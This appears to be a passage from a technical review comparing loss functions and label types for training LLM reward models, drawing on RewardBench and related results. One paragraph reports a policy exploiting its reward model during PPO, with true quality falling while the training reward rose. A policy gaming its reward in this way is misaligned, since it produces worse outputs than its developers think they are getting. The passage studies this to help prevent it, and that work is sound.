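Log loss has the highest average in the table, but it isn't the best in any single category, and the top five averages are within 0.5 points of each other. The limited number of test pairs alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the paper reports no error bars for differences between training runs. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that log loss consistently outperforms the alternatives.

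Dividing every gap by T only rescales the scores, so with unlimited data and perfect training it would give the same ranking as log loss. The temperature row is still 1.5 points lower on Chat, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

Squared loss on gaps trails log loss by 1.5 points on average, mostly because of Chat, where it got about 20 more of the 358 pairs wrong. But it did best on Reasoning, which has 1,431 pairs. If every pair counted equally, it would trail log loss by only about 0.4 points, and focal loss would be level with log loss.

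The two other weak results have plausible explanations. Tempered log uses the same formula as Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise between log loss (k near 0) and absolute loss (k = 1), but with k above 1. A badly misranked pair then has even less influence than under absolute loss, which could explain the four points lost on Chat Hard. Separate classification trains the model to label each response as good or bad on its own, so differences between prompts no longer cancel. It did best on Safety, where one can often tell whether a response is acceptable without seeing the alternative.

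Reward models with the same accuracy can also differ in the scale of their rewards. If 90% of judges prefer A to B, a model trained with log loss predicts 90%, a reward gap of 2.20, while one trained with focal loss (γ = 2) predicts about 69%, a gap of 0.82. Both models rank the pair correctly, but under a KL penalty the smaller gap would move a policy less towards A.

The data make this a poor test of how the losses handle human disagreement. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels for 73% of the pairs by picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. These labels contain little random variation and can't form preference cycles. Nishimori and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, where absolute loss did better, are more relevant to noisy data.

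Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the loss. With log loss and the same base model, a public collection of 700,000 pairs scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and the selected 82,000 pairs scored 93.8. Filtering the 82,000 down to 66,000 gave 96.3, though Liu and colleagues were unsure whether this reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark. They also found that about 5,000 prompts in the 82,000-pair set might overlap with RewardBench, but removing them raised that set's score from 93.8 to 94.3.

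### Ratings against comparisons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested whether squared loss on ratings works better than log loss on comparisons. Earlier datasets had only one kind of label, which ruled out a direct test. The researchers therefore released comparisons of responses that people had already rated from 0 to 4, each with a strength m of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). After they removed near-ties and pairs with strong disagreement, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

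The study compared three losses: ordinary log loss, −log σ(Δ); the margin loss from Llama 2, −log σ(Δ − m); and scaled log loss, −m log σ(Δ), which has the same effect as including a pair m times. Here Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and m is how strongly people preferred the winner. When people called the winner much better (m = 3) and the model correctly scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the winner 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss therefore puts more of its weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

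The table gives RewardBench averages for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | From the language model | From the model already fitted to helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Log loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Log loss with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled log loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Small differences in the table mean little, partly because the researchers chose checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which introduces mild selection error.

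In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used the same two sets of labels and found a much larger difference. They trained reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Reward models trained with squared loss on ratings averaged 75.6 on RewardBench, and those trained with log loss averaged 62.6. Training on ratings gave the higher score for 37 of the 40 language models.

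They suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger models and might disappear at 70 billion parameters, which would reconcile the two studies. Their own results don't show the gap shrinking with size. It averages about 17 points for the 19 models with more than 7 billion parameters and 9 points for the smaller ones.

Failed training is a better explanation. The log-loss model built on Falcon3-7B got only 50.6% of the pairs right in Chat, the easiest category, which is no better than guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with log loss. Their models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 when trained with log loss and 83.2 when trained on ratings. Liu and colleagues reached 92.5 from the same base model using log loss and twelve times as many pairs, so log loss can work at this size given enough good data.

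The comparison also favoured ratings in other ways. The rating models trained for two passes over the data and the log-loss models for one, though a second pass might not have helped log loss, since Wang and colleagues found that it caused overfitting. The rating models predicted five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Ahrabian and colleagues combined these using the weights that ranked the most validation comparisons correctly, so the rating models benefited from some comparisons too. The rating models also trained on responses that the comparison data left out because annotators could not choose between them.

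The weights given to the five qualities could matter a lot. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma-2B-it on the same kind of ratings and got 55.8, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues got 64.6 from that model. One likely reason is that the lower score came from a simple average of the five qualities. Log loss did better in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' test, at 64.2, but the model trained with it used 40,000 comparisons from another dataset.

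### Is it the loss or the label?

A rating can carry more information than a choice, whatever loss is used to fit it. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to assuming that a judge perceives the true gap Δ plus logistic noise and reports only which response seemed better. If the judge reported the perceived gap as a number, each judgement would have a Fisher information of ⅓ about Δ, compared with w = q(1 − q), which is at most ¼, for the choice alone.

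| Share who prefer A | Information in the choice | Share of the information in the sensed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 3% |

Recording preference strength therefore helps most when one response is clearly better. Real ratings contain less information than this calculation suggests, because people round to a few grades and are less consistent when they rate responses separately. For close pairs, a comparison can add information that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

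Two of their results help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the loss. They took the model already fitted to helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0, converted the ratings into comparisons and continued training with scaled log loss. The score was then 92.9, so changing the loss without new judgements did not improve it. When they used the direct comparisons instead, with the same loss and starting model, the score was 93.7, a gain of 0.8 points that came from the labels. The gain is small relative to the noise, but it fits the rest of the table, where the scaled loss beat ordinary log loss by using the strength of each preference, which ordinary log loss ignores.

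### When does it help to turn ratings into differences?

A developer with ratings can fit each rating separately or fit the difference between two ratings on the same prompt. Taking the difference cancels anything that shifts both ratings equally, such as the difficulty of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues split each true reward into a part that the model can represent and a part that depends only on the prompt. If the model can't represent the prompt part, their error bound for separate fitting has a floor that more data does not remove. Taking differences removes this floor but also discards information about absolute levels, which is a disadvantage when most responses to a prompt are about equally good and the differences are mostly noise.

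Their simulation shows both effects. It used 200 prompts with eight responses each, and responses to the same prompt usually shared the feature that determined their value. With no prompt effect, separate fitting led to better choices. When only 2% of responses had the less common form of that feature, separate fitting still led to better choices until the prompt effect was large enough, beyond which fitting differences did better.

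They then trained linear scorers on the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Existing reward models supplied the ratings for up to 512 responses to each of 800 prompts. Training on differences gave significantly lower regret on new prompts when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512, regret was 9.7% to 24.0% lower, depending on which reward model supplied the ratings.

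Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so these gains may not carry over to them. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, in which the converted ratings came in pairs and added nothing. Lee and colleagues use squared loss for both methods in their main analysis and leave open whether the same trade-off holds for log loss.

### Training on both kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues train one network with two outputs. One output learns from comparisons with log loss, the other learns from ratings with squared loss, and the total loss is the sum of the two. The outputs share everything except their final layers, so training on either kind of label can improve the representation that both use.

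With Gemma-2B-it and 40,000 comparisons, adding the ratings raised the comparison output's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0. With 400,000 comparisons and a larger set of ratings written by GPT models, the score rose from 68.2 to 72.8. The rating output improved by 4 to 14 points across four combinations of base model and data. The joint model always had more labels than the models it beat, so these gains show that the two kinds of label complement each other, but not that summing the losses is better in itself.

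The joint model was also harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the smaller reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. During PPO with ordinary log loss, the stand-in's scores rose slowly and then fell, although the training reward kept rising. With joint training, the stand-in's scores kept rising. In best-of-N tests with up to 405 responses, its scores also fell under log loss and rose under joint training when the reward model was built on Gemma-2B-it. The advantage was less clear with a stronger base model, Mistral-7B, and prompts unlike the training data, where the log-loss model showed no clear sign of exploitation either.

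### What leading reward models use

Models trained on ratings and models trained with log loss have both led RewardBench. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which learned from ratings, was among the top models in 2024. Skywork's Gemma-2-27B model, trained with ordinary log loss, then took first place. By October 2024, a model from Wang and colleagues had overtaken it with a score of 94.1. They trained the model on ratings, continued with scaled log loss, and extrapolated the change in its weights.

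In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the successor to Skywork's earlier work, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary log loss and changed the data. They collected 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million, selected with the help of human annotators and language models. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the earlier 27-billion-parameter model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Adding 12 million pairs without careful selection did not improve on the first model trained in the process.

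Liu and colleagues also compared the older Gemma model with versions that other groups had trained with modified losses. None had a higher average across the benchmarks than the original. One of them, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored higher than the original on RewardBench (95.0 to 94.3) but slightly lower on average (71.0 to 71.2). They caution that this result covers only one family of models.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

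A reward model can score high on RewardBench and still have a serious weakness. The older Gemma model scored 94.3 on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the better response despite differences in style. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks did not reliably improve. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores had a weak or inverse relationship with the quality of the resulting policies or best-of-N choices.

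Newer benchmarks may be better guides for best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) was designed with best-of-N in mind and reports that its accuracy scores are a strong signal of performance there. For PPO, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on how the reward model fitted into the rest of the training. The paper therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model within their own training setup instead of downloading the model.

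One reason is that a benchmark tests a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model to whatever the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when these two sets of responses differ substantially. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the reward scores are, as the focal-loss example showed.

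The training algorithm can matter more than either. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE. On Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to difficult user questions, the starting model scored 55.7. PPO raised the score to 58.6, while REINFORCE raised it to 85.0.

PPO with an older reward model, which had learned from ratings, produced a policy that scored only 49.3, below where it started. The older reward model also scored lower on RewardBench, 88.8 against 94.1, so in this case the less accurate reward model produced the worse policy. But the two reward models differed in their base model and labels as well as their loss, and only the newer one had a second round of PPO. In DPO, where the researchers could change the loss and keep the rest of the setup similar, the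 ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9, a difference well within the margin of error.
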